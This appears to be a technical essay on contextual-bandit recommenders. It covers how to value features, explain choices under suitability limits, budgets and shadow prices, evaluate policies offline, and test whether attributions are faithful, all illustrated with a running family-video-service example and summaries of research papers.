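A feature can affect some items more than others and still not help the policy choose between them. Shchetkina and Berman (2024), in *When Is Heterogeneity Actionable for Personalization?*, illustrate this with two text messages to customers. Spending rises with the customer's income after message A and falls with it after message B. In one version, average spending is 24.5 after A and 26.5 after B, and the two messages do equally well at an ordinary income. Choosing the message by income then raises the average to 26.9, compared with 26.5 for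 sending everyone B. In the other version, the slopes are the same but the averages are 19.5 and 31.5. Message B is then better for practically everyone, so income has no value to the policy.

Shchetkina and Berman also applied five personalisation methods to two large field experiments on messages encouraging flu vaccination. Choosing messages by personal characteristics improved on the best single message by 18% in one experiment and 4% in the other. They attribute much of the gap to the first experiment's more informative features.

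Zhao and Jiang's incremental-effect score measures whether a feature changes the best item. It divides the feature's values into bins and compares the best item in each bin with the item that is best overall:

HIE(x) = Σ_b (N_b / N) × [ P_b(reward | best item in bin b) − P_b(reward | best item overall) ]

N_b is the number of visits in bin b, N is the total number of visits, and P_b is the reward rate within the bin. With no limit, Cartoon is the best single item for the family video service, at 0.335 per visit. On the 30% of visits that follow a recent thriller, Thriller earns 0.63 and Cartoon 0.30, so the history feature scores 0.3 × (0.63 − 0.30) = 0.099. On the 80% of visits from adult profiles, Thriller earns 0.335 and Cartoon 0.285, so the child-profile feature scores 0.8 × (0.335 − 0.285) = 0.04. The evening feature scores zero.

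The child profile scores 0.04 here, although its value gain is zero. The incremental-effect score measures what a feature adds when the service has no other feature, while value gain measures what it adds when the service already has all the others. Knowing who is watching helps a service that has no viewing history, but adds nothing once the service has one. A Shapley value averages what a feature adds across both situations and any in which the service has only some of the other features.

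| Feature (no limit) | Added to no features | Removed from all features | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evening | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Child profile | 0.040 | 0 | 0.020 |
| Recent thriller | 0.099 | 0.059 | 0.079 |

*Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (Morzywołek, Gilbert and Luedtke, 2025) compares the same three measures for medical treatments. Testing features alone misses those that matter only in combination. Removing features one at a time misses those with a close substitute, and the Shapley value can also be near zero for a feature with many substitutes. The removal column is useful to an operator who wants to delete one feature from a working system. The first column is more useful for designing a system from scratch.

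*A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* (2026) describes versions of Pinterest's system that were each trained on a single group of features. User features did best, the history of a user's actions did about as well, and context information did much worse. Context may still help the full system, since Pinterest didn't test that system without it.

Zhao and Jiang also propose a divergence score, which measures how much further apart the items' reward distributions are within the bins than overall. A feature can score above zero even if it never changes which item is best. In the family video example, the evening gets a small positive score because the same gap of a few points between two items' reward rates is statistically more distinct when both rates are low.

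They tested both scores on synthetic data, in ten trials of 50,000 samples with three items and ten features. Five features changed the items' relative rewards, two only correlated with the reward, and three were irrelevant. The scores identified the five relevant features, which also produced the highest rewards when used in LinUCB and two other bandits. Computing both scores took 2.7 seconds per trial, compared with 647 seconds for ranking the features by running LinUCB with them.

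A second test used 600,000 samples from a randomised experiment in which Roblox showed users one of four cover images. The scores broadly agreed with the rewards that bandits earned using the features, and a random feature that Zhao and Jiang added ranked last. Some of this agreement is expected, because a bandit that learns the best image for each bin will eventually earn roughly what the incremental-effect score predicts. The score is also biased upwards, because it uses the same data to pick each bin's best image and to measure that image's lead. Even an irrelevant feature therefore tends to score above zero, especially if it has many small bins. Measuring the lead on separate data would correct this.

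### When a limit needs the feature

With the suitability limit restored, the service earns 0.431 per visit. This is 0.003 less than without the limit because, on the 6% of visits with both a child profile and a recent thriller, the service shows Cartoon instead of an item predicted to earn 0.05 more.

| Feature removed | Reward without the limit | Reward with the limit | Visits that show Thriller to a child profile, with the limit |
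|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.434 | 0.431 | 0% |
| Evening | 0.434 | 0.431 | 0% |
| Child profile | 0.434 | 0.434 | 6% |
| Recent thriller | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0% |

Removing the child-profile feature raises the reward. Thriller's constraint score also depends on this feature. Without it, the best prediction of the score is its average over all visits, 0.05 + 0.60 × 0.2 = 0.17. This is under the limit of 0.30, so the limit no longer blocks Thriller for anyone, and the service shows it to a child profile on 6% of visits.

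The child profile would score −0.003 on a chart of value gain, so an operator following the chart would delete the one feature needed to apply the limit. Microsoft's advice to consider removing features that don't help the reward has the same weakness. Next to the change in reward, any such chart should show how often the policy without the feature would break each limit when judged with the full context.

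In practice the operator would have to estimate the −0.003 from logs, which hold no reward for Thriller with a child profile. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, prove what the inverse-propensity estimator does in this situation. Its bias is

−E[ Σ π′(a | x) × r(x, a) ]

where the sum covers the items that the logging policy never shows in context x. The estimator in effect assigns these items a reward of zero, and more data does not help.

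If the reward model is right, Thriller would earn an average of 0.55 on these visits, so the estimate for the policy without the child profile is 0.434 − 0.06 × 0.55 = 0.401. The service earns 0.431 now, so the child profile appears to have a value gain of +0.030. This happens to favor keeping the profile, but only because the estimator treats missing data as failure. A common variant divides by the total weight instead of the number of visits, which gives 0.427 for the reduced policy and a value gain of +0.004. Filling the gap with the reward model's predictions gives −0.003 again, but this relies on Thriller's untested child-profile weight of −0.10.

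*DOLCE* (2025) describes two other responses to missing data, one of which is to report bounds. The reward on the missing visits must lie between 0 and 1, so the reduced policy earns between 0.401 and 0.461. The child profile's value gain is therefore between −0.030 and +0.030, and the logs do not determine its sign.

The other response is to evaluate a different policy. If the service did not know who was watching and still had to keep Thriller away from children, it could not show Thriller to anyone. It would show Cartoon on every visit and earn 0.335. The child profile is then worth 0.431 − 0.335 = 0.096 per visit, more than the thriller history's 0.056, because it lets the service show Thriller to adults. If the service explores somewhat, its logs can also support this estimate, because the limit permits Cartoon on every visit. When a constraint depends on a feature, an operator should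 value that feature by comparing policies that all obey the constraint.

### A protocol for checking offline results

Even when the logs cover every item, offline estimates can mislead. Lee, Dash and colleagues (2026), in *When Offline Evaluation Misleads*, a paper from the online marketplace Thumbtack, study a bandit that chooses which push notification to send. Its real goal is a conversion, such as a purchase or booking, which may come weeks later, so the bandit learns from a faster substitute reward. They propose checking five things, in this order, before trusting any reported gain:

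1. Whether the messages that earn more of the substitute reward also produce more conversions.
2. Whether a policy that uses context beats both the best single message and a bandit without context.
3. Whether the reward arrives often enough for the bandit to learn from it.
4. Whether the confidence intervals are correct and enough of the log matches the policy under evaluation.
5. How long the delays in the reward and the conversions will put off a trustworthy result.

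The deployed system failed the opening check. Its same-day reward correlated with conversions across users, but across the five messages the rank correlation was about −0.8, so the bandit was learning to favour the messages that converted worst. Because five messages are too few to establish this firmly, Lee and colleagues reproduced the effect in a simulation where the substitute reward had a correlation of +0.77 with the goal across individual events and −1.0 across messages. Optimising it produced 50% fewer successes than random choice. With a reward like this, value gain would be highest for the features that most steer the bandit towards the wrong messages.

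The comparison with the best single message matters because much of what looks like personalisation is just a good choice of item. The family video service without its limit earns 0.137 more than random choice, but 0.038 of that comes from showing Cartoon to everyone, so the context features are worth 0.099 together. In simulations with five messages and no possible benefit from context, the contextual policy still beat random choice by 11.6%. In 31% of these runs, the message that looked best in the training data was not the best in the evaluation data. A contextual policy avoids relying entirely on a wrong message because it spreads its choices, and this can look like a benefit of personalisation. On Thumbtack's own data, only the contextual policy beat random choice, but its estimated advantage over the best single message was close to zero, in which case the context features have little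 or no value to divide among them.

The opposite mistake is also possible. In another simulation, every message did equally well on average, but each was best for a fifth of users. A test comparing the averages found no difference (p = 0.75), although choosing messages by context doubled the reward.

A dashboard that selects estimates for their narrow confidence intervals can give users false certainty. Lee and colleagues evaluated a policy on about 10,000 real impressions from the fashion site ZOZOTOWN, where its true click rate was 0.00420. An estimate based only on a reward model had an interval of 0.00438 to 0.00474, which excludes the true rate. Intervals from inverse-propensity methods were about twenty times wider but contained the true rate.

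An estimate for a finished policy also doesn't measure how quickly the bandit learns. Two simulated rewards that favoured the same policy, one observed on every event and the other on 10% of events, tied when the bandit trained on the whole log at once. When Lee and colleagues replayed the log step by step, the policy trained on the frequent reward was 50 percentage points ahead early on. Value gain doesn't measure learning speed either, so it can miss that a feature may improve the final policy but slow down learning.

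Thumbtack later ran a new test with the reward that the protocol had selected. The old one-day reward would again have promoted messages that ranked in the middle or at the bottom after 25 days. In the one group of users where the messages clearly differed in effect, the policy matched messages to people 43% better than random assignment, though Lee and colleagues label this finding exploratory. The overall business result showed no improvement. They attribute this to the five messages working about equally well in the group that produced most of the conversions, where using context features to choose a message could make little difference. They did not randomise users between the old and new rewards, so the test doesn't show how much changing the reward achieved.

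## Explaining how a choice fits its constraints

On the visit with a child profile and a recent thriller, the service showed Cartoon because Thriller was over the suitability limit. An attribution of predicted reward leaves this out, and a chart of value gain makes the child profile look harmful. A full explanation also covers how close the choice came to violating the constraint, whether the constraint changed the choice, and how much it reduced the reward. How to answer these questions depends on the kind of constraint.

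### Hard rules, penalties and budgets

A hard rule applies to each choice separately and excludes every item that breaks it. A penalty lowers an item's score by its constraint score times a weight, but doesn't exclude the item. A budget or exposure target applies to many choices taken together. For example, it might limit how often the service may show a licensed film in a month, or set the share of recommendations that must go to small producers.

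| Constraint | Margin left | Binding if | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard rule | Limit minus the item's constraint score | Lifting the rule would change the choice | Reward given up on this visit |
| Penalty | The chosen item's lead after the penalty | A weight of zero would change the choice | The weight |
| Budget or exposure target | Amount left, compared with expected demand | The total would otherwise miss the target | Reward from one more unit |

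The family video service sets a hard limit of 0.30 on the constraint score. On this visit, the margin is 0.28 for Cartoon, 0.15 for News and −0.35 for Thriller. The method that divides a predicted reward can also divide a constraint score. Thriller's score averages 0.17 over all visits, and the active child profile adds 0.48, bringing it to 0.65. The evening and the recent thriller add nothing.

The limit is binding here because the service would otherwise have shown Thriller. If nobody had recently watched a thriller, Thriller would still be over the limit, but Cartoon would have outscored it by 0.65 to 0.20. The limit excludes Thriller on 20% of visits but changes the choice on only 6%, so an explanation that cites the limit whenever it excludes something will usually cite it when it didn't affect the choice.

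Removing the limit would increase the reward by 0.05 on this visit, but raising it from 0.30 to 0.31 would gain nothing, because Thriller stays excluded until the limit reaches 0.65. The shadow price, which measures the gain from a small loosening, is therefore zero even though the limit is binding. For a hard rule, the operator should report the reward given up and the limit at which the choice would change.

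### Learning a constraint from a teacher's examples

Some constraints are hard to write down. A parent may recognise an unsuitable film without being able to state the criteria. Balakrishnan, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018), in *Incorporating Behavioral Constraints in Online AI Systems*, built a contextual bandit that learns such a constraint from examples. Their algorithm, behaviour-constrained Thompson sampling, works in two phases:

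1. **Teaching.** For N rounds, the system sees a context and chooses an item, and a teacher marks the choice as acceptable or not. The system fits a linear model of the teacher's approval for each item.
2. **Recommending.** The teacher gives no more feedback. In each round, the system draws weights for both its reward model and its approval model, picks the item with the highest blended score, observes the reward and updates the reward model.

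The blended score of item k in context x is

σ(μₖ·x) + (1 − σ)(μᵉₖ·x)

where μₖ holds the drawn reward weights, μᵉₖ holds the drawn approval weights, and the operator sets σ between 0 and 1. At σ = 1 the system ignores the teacher, and at σ = 0 it ignores the reward. Dividing the score by σ shows that it is a penalty in another form, in which a unit of disapproval costs (1 − σ)/σ units of reward. A σ of 0.25 therefore corresponds to a penalty weight of 3.

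The main test used MovieLens film ratings, with 100 users as the arms and 1,000 films, described by their genres, as the contexts. In each round, the bandit received a film and chose a user to recommend it to, the reverse of the usual setup. MovieLens has no suitability rules, so Balakrishnan and colleagues created some. They assigned each user a random age, made a table of unsuitable genres for each age group, and barred a film for a user if any of its genres was unsuitable. The bandit saw only the teacher's answers about 200 films excluded from the later test, not the table itself.

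The results below come after 100,000 randomly chosen teaching examples and 50,000 recommendations. Regret is the average reward lost per round compared with the best possible choice.

| Version | Regret | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0 (approval only) | 0.277 | 0 |
| σ = 0.25 | 0.222 | 0 |
| σ = 0.50 | 0.193 | 212 |
| σ = 0.75 | 0.181 | 2,417 |
| σ = 1 (reward only) | about 0.18 | 27,654 |
| Knows the exact rules | 0.229 | 0 |

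Lowering σ from 1 to 0.75 removed 91% of the violations with almost no loss of reward. The loss may have been so small because the bandit could choose among 100 users. If a horror film is unsuitable for one user, there is probably another who likes it as much. A service choosing for one child from a small catalogue has fewer alternatives.

At σ = 0.25 the bandit also did slightly better than the version that knew the rules, but this is probably noise. That version does not use teaching, yet its regret ranged from 0.215 to 0.229 across runs with different amounts of it.

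The teaching was far more thorough than a parent could manage. Two hundred films and 100 users make 20,000 pairs, so 100,000 random questions cover each pair about five times. At σ = 0.25, the bandit made no violations after 100,000 random questions and 258 after 5,000 examples. When Thompson sampling selected the 100,000 questions instead, the bandit made 542 violations. A likely reason is that Thompson sampling soon concentrates on choices with high predicted approval, so it collects few examples of bad ones.

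A second test concerned warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose varies between patients. The context had 39 patient features, and the arms were low, medium and high doses. Balakrishnan and colleagues added a "no dose" arm and two invented features, assigned at random, and ruled that patients with both features should not get the drug. The bandit earned reward only for choosing the correct dose, so it lost reward whenever it obeyed the rule. At σ = 0.25, with 50,000 teaching examples, its regret was about the same as that of a version given the rule, but it broke the rule about 1,500 times in 20,000 trials. The paper reports nearly 20,000 violations for the other versions. This comparison is doubtful, because that many violations would mean an error in almost every trial, and the rule concerns only patients with both invented features. The bandit's own error rate of 7.5% is far too high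 for a medical rule, which should be a hard constraint.

### Splitting a feature's share into reward and constraint

Balakrishnan and colleagues' blended score makes choices easy to explain, although they did not use it for this purpose. Feature j contributes σμₖⱼxⱼ through the reward and (1 − σ)μᵉₖⱼxⱼ through the constraint, and these contributions, summed over all features, equal the score exactly. As with any Thompson sampling system, the operator must store the drawn weights to reproduce the contributions.

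Suppose the family video service replaces its hard limit with a penalty of 0.5 times the constraint score.

| | Cartoon | Thriller | Thriller minus Cartoon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted reward | 0.60 | 0.65 | +0.05 |
| Penalty | −0.01 | −0.325 | −0.315 |
| Score | 0.59 | 0.325 | −0.265 |

Thriller leads on predicted reward but loses once the penalty applies. The difference also divides by feature, measured from the average visit:

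| Thriller minus Cartoon | Through reward | Through constraint | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −0.02 | −0.075 | −0.095 |
| Evening | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Child profile | −0.28 | −0.24 | −0.52 |
| Recent thriller | +0.35 | 0 | +0.35 |
| Total | +0.05 | −0.315 | −0.265 |

The child profile's total of −0.52 combines a prediction about what children watch with a judgement about what they should watch. An operator needs to see the two separately because they are based on different evidence. The reward part depends on Thriller's untested weight for child profiles, while the constraint part depends on how the service rates suitability. Because Shapley values are linear, the total could still be split this way if either model were nonlinear.

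The choice flips when the penalty weight falls to 0.05/0.63, or about 0.08. Any weight between that and about 13 produces the same choice in all eight contexts, but the child profile's constraint part goes from −0.04 to −6.4 across that range. A large constraint part therefore doesn't mean that the constraint often changes what people see, so the operator should also report the weight at which the choice flips.

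A penalty also gives weaker protection than a hard limit, which keeps Thriller from being shown to a child regardless of its predicted reward. With a penalty weight of 0.5, the service would show Thriller to a child if its predicted reward rose by more than 0.265, for instance after a retraining error.

A follow-up, *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* (2018), keeps the reward and the constraint in separate policies. One policy pursues reward and the other imitates demonstrations of acceptable behaviour. At each step, a contextual bandit uses the context to choose which policy acts. An operator can see which policy acted at each step, which is easier to interpret than a blend of two scores. However, the bandit's choice of policy still has to be explained, and the bandit itself learns from a weighted sum of reward and constraint. *Building Ethically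 Bounded AI* (2018) presents both systems as ways to set ethical limits by example, and notes that the blended version lets the operator decide how far those limits override users' preferences.

### Reward decomposition

Many services weigh several goals at once, such as viewing time, suitability, variety and licence costs. Reward decomposition keeps a separate prediction for each. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, developed it to explain the actions of agents that plan ahead. If the reward is a sum of named types, the predicted future reward is a sum too:

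Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

Q_c(s, a) is the future reward of type c that the agent expects if it takes action a in situation s. A reward-difference explanation lists the gap between two actions for each reward type, Δ_c = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂). For Cartoon over Thriller, the gaps are −0.05 for predicted viewing and +0.315 for suitability.

With ten or more reward types the list becomes hard to read, so Juozapaitis and colleagues shorten it to a minimal sufficient explanation:

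1. Add up the sizes of all the reasons against the chosen action, and call the total d.
2. Take the reasons in its favour, largest first, until their sum exceeds d. These are the critical advantages.
3. Add up the critical advantages without the smallest one, and call the total v.
4. Take the reasons against, largest first, until their sum exceeds v. These are the critical disadvantages, and they show why a shorter list of advantages would not be enough.

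The same steps work on the feature table above, with each cell as a reason. The only reason against Cartoon is the recent thriller, so d is 0.35. The largest reason for it is the child profile's effect through reward, at 0.28, which is less than d. Adding the profile's effect through the constraint, at 0.24, brings the sum to 0.52. These two effects are the critical advantages, v is 0.28, and the recent thriller is the critical disadvantage. The explanation leaves out the two baseline entries and the evening. It shows that the child profile outweighed the recent thriller only when both of the profile's effects were counted.

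For an agent that plans ahead, all the parts must describe the same future behaviour. An earlier method, HRA, trains each part as if the agent would then pursue only that type of reward. Juozapaitis and colleagues tested it in a small grid with gold, treasure, cliffs and a monster. In the cell below the treasure, the HRA agent should have moved up to collect it, which ends the game. Instead, it walked into a wall until time ran out. Its "gold" part predicted extra reward for every move that kept the game going, because an agent pursuing only gold could still collect some, although the full agent never did.

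Juozapaitis and colleagues instead update every part on the assumption that the agent next takes the action with the highest total. They proved that this converges to the best policy and the correct parts for problems small enough to fit in a table. A recommender that predicts only the immediate response avoids the problem, because its predictions don't depend on later actions. The problem returns when a service predicts a longer-term outcome, such as a year of subscriptions.

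Decomposition can also expose a badly balanced reward. In a simulated moon landing, the critical reasons for firing the engine near the landing pad were a penalty for high speed and a reward for being near the pad, both of which the simulator's designers had added to help the agent learn. The penalty for crashing, the outcome that mattered, hardly affected the decision. An operator could use decomposition to check whether suitability ever changes a recommendation or only appears in the formula.

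These case studies were for experts, while *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) tested bar charts of reward types on non-experts. The method has since become standard for explaining actions by expected reward. Eight of the ten such papers in Saulières's *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which reviews more than 250 papers, use decomposition. *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Extended Reality Codec Adaptation* (2024) applies it to engineering, using reward differences and minimal sufficient explanations to compare agents' actions. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) also splits each type of reward by when the agent expects to receive it. For a recommender, this could separate a view today from a cancelled subscription next month.

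Decomposition requires a reward with named parts, but in many systems the code doesn't separate them. *TalkToAgent* (2025) uses a language model to rewrite a reward function's code into separate, named components. An operator could test the result by checking that the components add up to the original reward on logged visits, though this wouldn't show that the names are right. A model already trained on the total reward would still predict only the total, so the service would also have to train a prediction for each component.

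### Where the price of a constraint comes from

An operator can choose a penalty weight by trial and error, or derive it as the shadow price of a limit on an average. Suppose the service may choose any policy π whose average constraint score is at most b:

maximise E[ Σₐ π(a | x) r(x, a) ] subject to E[ Σₐ π(a | x) c(x, a) ] ≤ b

Here r is the predicted reward and c is the constraint score. Give the constraint a price λ ≥ 0, and add λ times the unused allowance to the objective:

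E[ Σₐ π(a | x) (r(x, a) − λc(x, a)) ] + λb

For a fixed λ, the visits no longer depend on one another. The best policy picks the item with the highest r − λc on each visit, which is the penalty rule from before. The best value under the limit is then

V(b) = min over λ ≥ 0 of { E[ maxₐ (r(x, a) − λc(x, a)) ] + λb }

At the minimising λ, a small change in λ has no first-order effect, so a small change in the limit b affects the best achievable reward V only through the term λb. The penalty weight λ is therefore the slope of V, which is the reward gained per unit of loosening the limit. If the limit has no effect, λ is zero. The argument requires a policy that can randomise between items, which makes the problem a linear programme.

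In the family video service, the price takes three values.

| Average constraint score allowed | Who sees Thriller after a recent thriller | Shadow price |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.065 | Everyone | 0 |
| 0.027 to 0.065 | All adult profiles and some child profiles | 0.08 |
| 0.02 to 0.027 | Some adult profiles, no child profiles | 13.3 |

Replacing Thriller with Cartoon for child profiles loses the least reward per unit of reduction in the average constraint score. It lowers reward by 0.05 and the constraint score by 0.63, a ratio of 0.08. Once no child sees Thriller, any further reduction has to come from adults, for whom reward falls by 0.40 and the constraint score by only 0.03, a ratio of 13. Penalty weights between these two ratios all led to the same choices.

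Under an average limit, the service can treat identical visits differently. If the limit is 0.05, the service can show Thriller on about 60% of visits with a child profile and a recent thriller, and must show Cartoon on the rest, even though the context features are the same on all of them. An average limit also protects children poorly, since the service could meet it while showing Thriller to most of the children concerned.

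### When other people's requests affect the choice

A budget ties one person's recommendation to everyone else's requests. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Hierarchical Adaptive Contextual Bandits for Resource Constraint based Recommendation*, study a system that can make only a fixed number of recommendations over a known number of visits. It groups users into classes and gives class j a probability pⱼ of receiving a recommendation:

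maximise Σⱼ pⱼφⱼuⱼ subject to Σⱼ pⱼφⱼ ≤ b/τ

Here φⱼ is class j's share of visits, uⱼ is its expected reward, b is the number of recommendations left and τ is the number of visits left. The solution ranks the classes by expected reward and serves them in that order until the budget runs out. The last class it reaches may get recommendations only some of the time.

Suppose three classes make up 20%, 30% and 50% of visits, in descending order of expected reward, and the remaining budget covers 35% of the remaining visits. The system serves everyone in the top class, half of the middle class and nobody in the bottom class. If heavy use then shrinks the budget until it covers only 20% of the remaining visits, the middle class gets nothing. A member of that class who returns with the same features will no longer receive recommendations.

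No attribution to that person's features can explain the change. The operator could add the ratio b/τ to the context and give it a share of the attribution, which would show that the budget mattered but not whose requests had used it. The shadow price, here the expected reward of the last class the system serves, gives a more compact explanation. Given the price, a person's own features determine whether they get a recommendation, except in that last class, where chance also plays a part. Everyone else's requests affect the decision only through the price. A complete explanation should therefore report the price at the time of the request, so the service has to log it.

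Exposure targets work in a similar way. Usunier, Do and Dohmatob (2022), in *Fast Online Ranking with Fairness of Exposure*, consider recommenders that must share attention fairly among items. Because an item's exposure is a sum over all users, the best ranking for one user depends on the rankings of the others. Computing them all together is too slow for a large service, so their algorithm adjusts each item's score at every request, using a record of what it has shown so far. The adjustment comes from the slope of the overall objective. If the objective adds a bonus of β log(η + v) for each item with exposure v, where β and η are constants, the item's score becomes

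predicted reward + β/(η + v)

The second term is large for items that few people have seen and shrinks as their exposure grows.

Suppose the family video service adopts this rule with β = 0.01 and η = 0.05. On an evening visit with an adult profile and no recent thriller, the predicted rewards are 0.40 for Cartoon and 0.35 for News. At first the service has never shown News and has shown Cartoon on 76% of visits, so News wins by 0.55 to 0.41. Once News has appeared on 20% of visits and Cartoon's share has fallen to 56%, Cartoon wins by 0.42 to 0.39. The visitor's features explain the predicted rewards, which are the same in both cases, so the winner changes only because the exposure record does. The score is exactly the sum of the predicted reward and an exposure term that contains no information about the visitor.

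Some targets do involve the visitor. For example, Usunier and colleagues propose an objective of showing each item evenly to different groups, so that a job advertisement reaches similar proportions of men and women. If women have seen the advertisement less often, its score rises for women. A plain attribution would show that gender influenced the recommendation, which sounds like discrimination. Splitting gender's share into reward and constraint would show that the effect came from the fairness target.

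### Weighting attributions by shadow prices

Shadow prices can also help to identify which constraint mattered most when a neural network makes the choice. Afifi (2026), in *Constraint-Anchored Attribution*, developed such a method for networks that build a solution step by step, such as a delivery route one stop at a time. It scores each family of constraints k by

Λₖ = λₖ × Σ |gradient × input|

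where the sum runs over the input features that belong to the family. The calculation has four steps:

1. Group the input features by family, such as vehicle capacity, time windows and distances.
2. Compute how quickly the log-probability of the chosen action changes with each feature, multiply by the feature's value, and add up the absolute results within each family.
3. Solve a relaxed version of the whole problem that allows fractional decisions, and average the absolute shadow prices within each family to get λₖ.
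4. Multiply the two. The family with the highest product is the explanation.

The shadow prices correct for plain gradients' tendency to favour families with many input numbers. However, the relaxation introduces its own distortions. In the family video service, it would allow a mix of 44% Thriller and 56% Cartoon, whose average constraint score is exactly 0.30. The limit would then have a shadow price of 0.08, even though loosening it slightly would not benefit the real service.

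To test the method, Afifi needed an independent way to identify which family of inputs mattered. He made random changes to one family at a time and looked for the smallest change that altered the network's choice and left a valid problem. He used the family containing that change as the reference answer. He had to check validity because about 81% of unfiltered changes to the delivery problem produced something impossible, such as a negative demand or a time window that closed before it opened.

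| Problem | Tested choices | Plain gradients | With shadow prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries with capacities and time windows | 344 | 75% | 97% |
| Collecting prizes within a travel budget | 281 | 35% | 77% |
| Assigning factory jobs to machines | 59 | 100% | 100% |

The percentages are rates of agreement with the reference answer. Afifi had predicted the tie on factory jobs, where the family with the largest gradients also has the highest shadow price.

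The results are weaker evidence about constraints than they appear. In the prize problem, the leading reference family was the prizes, which are the route's objective, rather than the travel budget that limits it. In each problem, the same family led the reference answers in every configuration, so a rule that always named that family might also score well, but the paper reports no such comparison. Adding up the prices within a family instead of averaging them also changed the top family in every tested case of the prize problem. Afifi chose averaging because it avoids favouring families with many constraints, but also because it recovers the reference answer. Another way of estimating the prices agreed with the reference in none of the cases.

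All three problems are about routing or scheduling. The method could suit a recommender that assembles a page one item at a time under quotas and budgets, but the tests don't show how well it would work there. For a service that picks a single item, removing each constraint in turn and rerunning the policy is simpler and gives an exact answer.

### Changing the constraint instead of the context

The counterfactuals in an earlier section changed the context and kept the constraints fixed. An operator may also want to know how far a constraint would have to move for the choice to change. In the family video service, the recommender would choose Thriller if the limit were raised from 0.30 to 0.65, or if the child profile added 0.25 to Thriller's constraint score instead of 0.60. It would not choose News at any limit, because Cartoon has a lower constraint score and a higher predicted reward.

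Kurtz, Birbil and den Hertog (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Linear Optimization*, study such changes in linear programmes, where both the objective and the constraints may change. They distinguish three types:

- **Weak:** after the change, at least one of the best solutions has the desired property.
- **Strong:** after the change, all of the best solutions have it.
- **Relative:** after the change, some permitted solution has it and costs no more than a set multiple of the original cost.

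In the penalty version of the family video service, Thriller and Cartoon tie at a weight of exactly 0.05/0.63, so this weight is a weak explanation for showing Thriller, while any lower weight is a strong one. But no strong explanation is closest to the original weight of 0.5, because another is always slightly nearer to the tie. Kurtz and colleagues show that this can happen in general, which makes the search numerically unstable.

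In their example, an aid agency buys the cheapest food basket that meets requirements for energy, protein and fat. The best plan buys 1,750 grams of wheat from one supplier. A second supplier wants to know how to change its prices so that the agency buys at least 100 grams of its beans and 250 grams of its rice. The relative explanation cuts the price of the second supplier's wheat from 500 to 29. The agency could then afford a basket with the beans and rice at the original cost, but the cheapest basket would contain only the second supplier's wheat. The weak explanation cuts the price of beans from 1,434 to 150 and the price of rice from 1,336 to 75. A basket with the beans and rice then ties for cheapest, but the solver still bought wheat from the first supplier. A two-hour search found no strong explanation.

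When the supplier could also change the nutrients in its food, which are part of the constraints, the solver did find a strong explanation, but it included beans that cost nothing and contained no energy. Changes to constraints therefore need plausibility limits as much as changes to context do.

Relative explanations are the easiest to compute. Under certain conditions on which parameters can change together, they take about as long as solving the original problem, and for the full food-basket problem they took milliseconds. But as the wheat example shows, they only show what would be affordable, so an operator should rerun the optimiser before promising anyone a different result. Ordinary sensitivity analysis measures how far a parameter can move without changing the best solution, while a counterfactual starts from the desired solution and searches for a parameter change that would allow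 it.

Yes-or-no decisions, such as whether an item appears on a page, are much harder to explain than the quantities in a linear programme. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Integer Optimization Problems*, Engelhardt, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) prove that, under standard assumptions, even deciding whether an explanation exists is harder than ordinary integer optimisation when only one constraint can change. Checking a proposed change requires solving a hard optimisation problem. They tested their algorithms on 960 cases with up to 40 items, allowing each parameter to change by 5%. The algorithms found the smallest change in 668 cases and established that none existed in 250. The other 42 reached the ten-hour time limit.

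The search is simpler when only the level of one limit can change, as when a producer wants to know how much larger a quota would have to be for its film to appear. The operator can try the possible levels, starting with those closest to the current one. At each level it solves the problem twice, once normally and once with the film required, and stops when the two best values are equal. This gives a weak explanation, so the recommender might still choose an equally good selection without the film.

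## Testing whether an attribution matches what the model relies on

Anyone can check an explanation of the family video service against its table of weights. A neural network has no such table, so an operator needs other evidence that the model relied on the features ranked highest in an attribution. Researchers call this match between the attribution and the model faithfulness, or sometimes fidelity. Sarpong and Commey define it as whether an attribution reports what the model does rather than what a person would do with the same input.

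An explanation can be plausible, meaning that a reader finds it convincing, without matching what the model relies on. A family might accept "because it is evening" as the reason Cartoon was recommended, even though the evening had no effect on the choice. Many systems learn to write explanations by imitating customer reviews. *FIRE* (Sani, Meskin and colleagues, 2025) objects that this confuses a user's opinion with the system's reasoning and can produce fluent text that doesn't explain why the item appeared.

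An attribution can be stable without being faithful. An explainer that named the evening on every visit would be perfectly stable, but it would usually be wrong about what the model relied on. A faithful attribution can also be misleading about the world. If an earlier policy's choices inflated the weight the model gives the evening, a faithful attribution reflects that inflated weight.

Papers also define terms differently. *Knowledge is Power, Understanding is Impact* (2023) defines fidelity as the share of recommended items for which a method can produce any explanation. The 61% it reports for one method on MovieLens therefore doesn't measure whether the explanations were right.

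Sarpong and Commey point out that even papers that agree on what faithfulness means measure it in ways that are not equivalent. One measure is how much the prediction falls when the top features are removed, and another is how well the prediction holds up when only those features are kept. A third checks whether the shares add up to the prediction minus the baseline. Shapley values pass this third check by construction, but a wrong attribution can pass it too. Cartoon scores 0.265 above the average, and an attribution that credited all of that to the recent thriller would pass, even though the thriller lowers Cartoon's score.

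### The argument behind removal tests

Most tests of faithfulness remove features and watch the output. They rest on a short argument:

1. The more a model relies on a feature, the further the item's score falls when the feature is gone.
2. Replacing a feature's value with a neutral one is equivalent to taking the feature away.
3. A faithful ranking therefore makes the score fall as fast as possible when a tester replaces features from the top down.
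4. So if one ranking makes the score fall faster than another, it is the more faithful of the two.

A deletion test records the score after each replacement and reports the average, or the area under the curve, where lower is better. An insertion test starts from a blank input and restores the highest-ranked features first, so higher is better. Both tests take little compute and need no human judges, which explains much of their popularity, but each step of the argument for them can fail.

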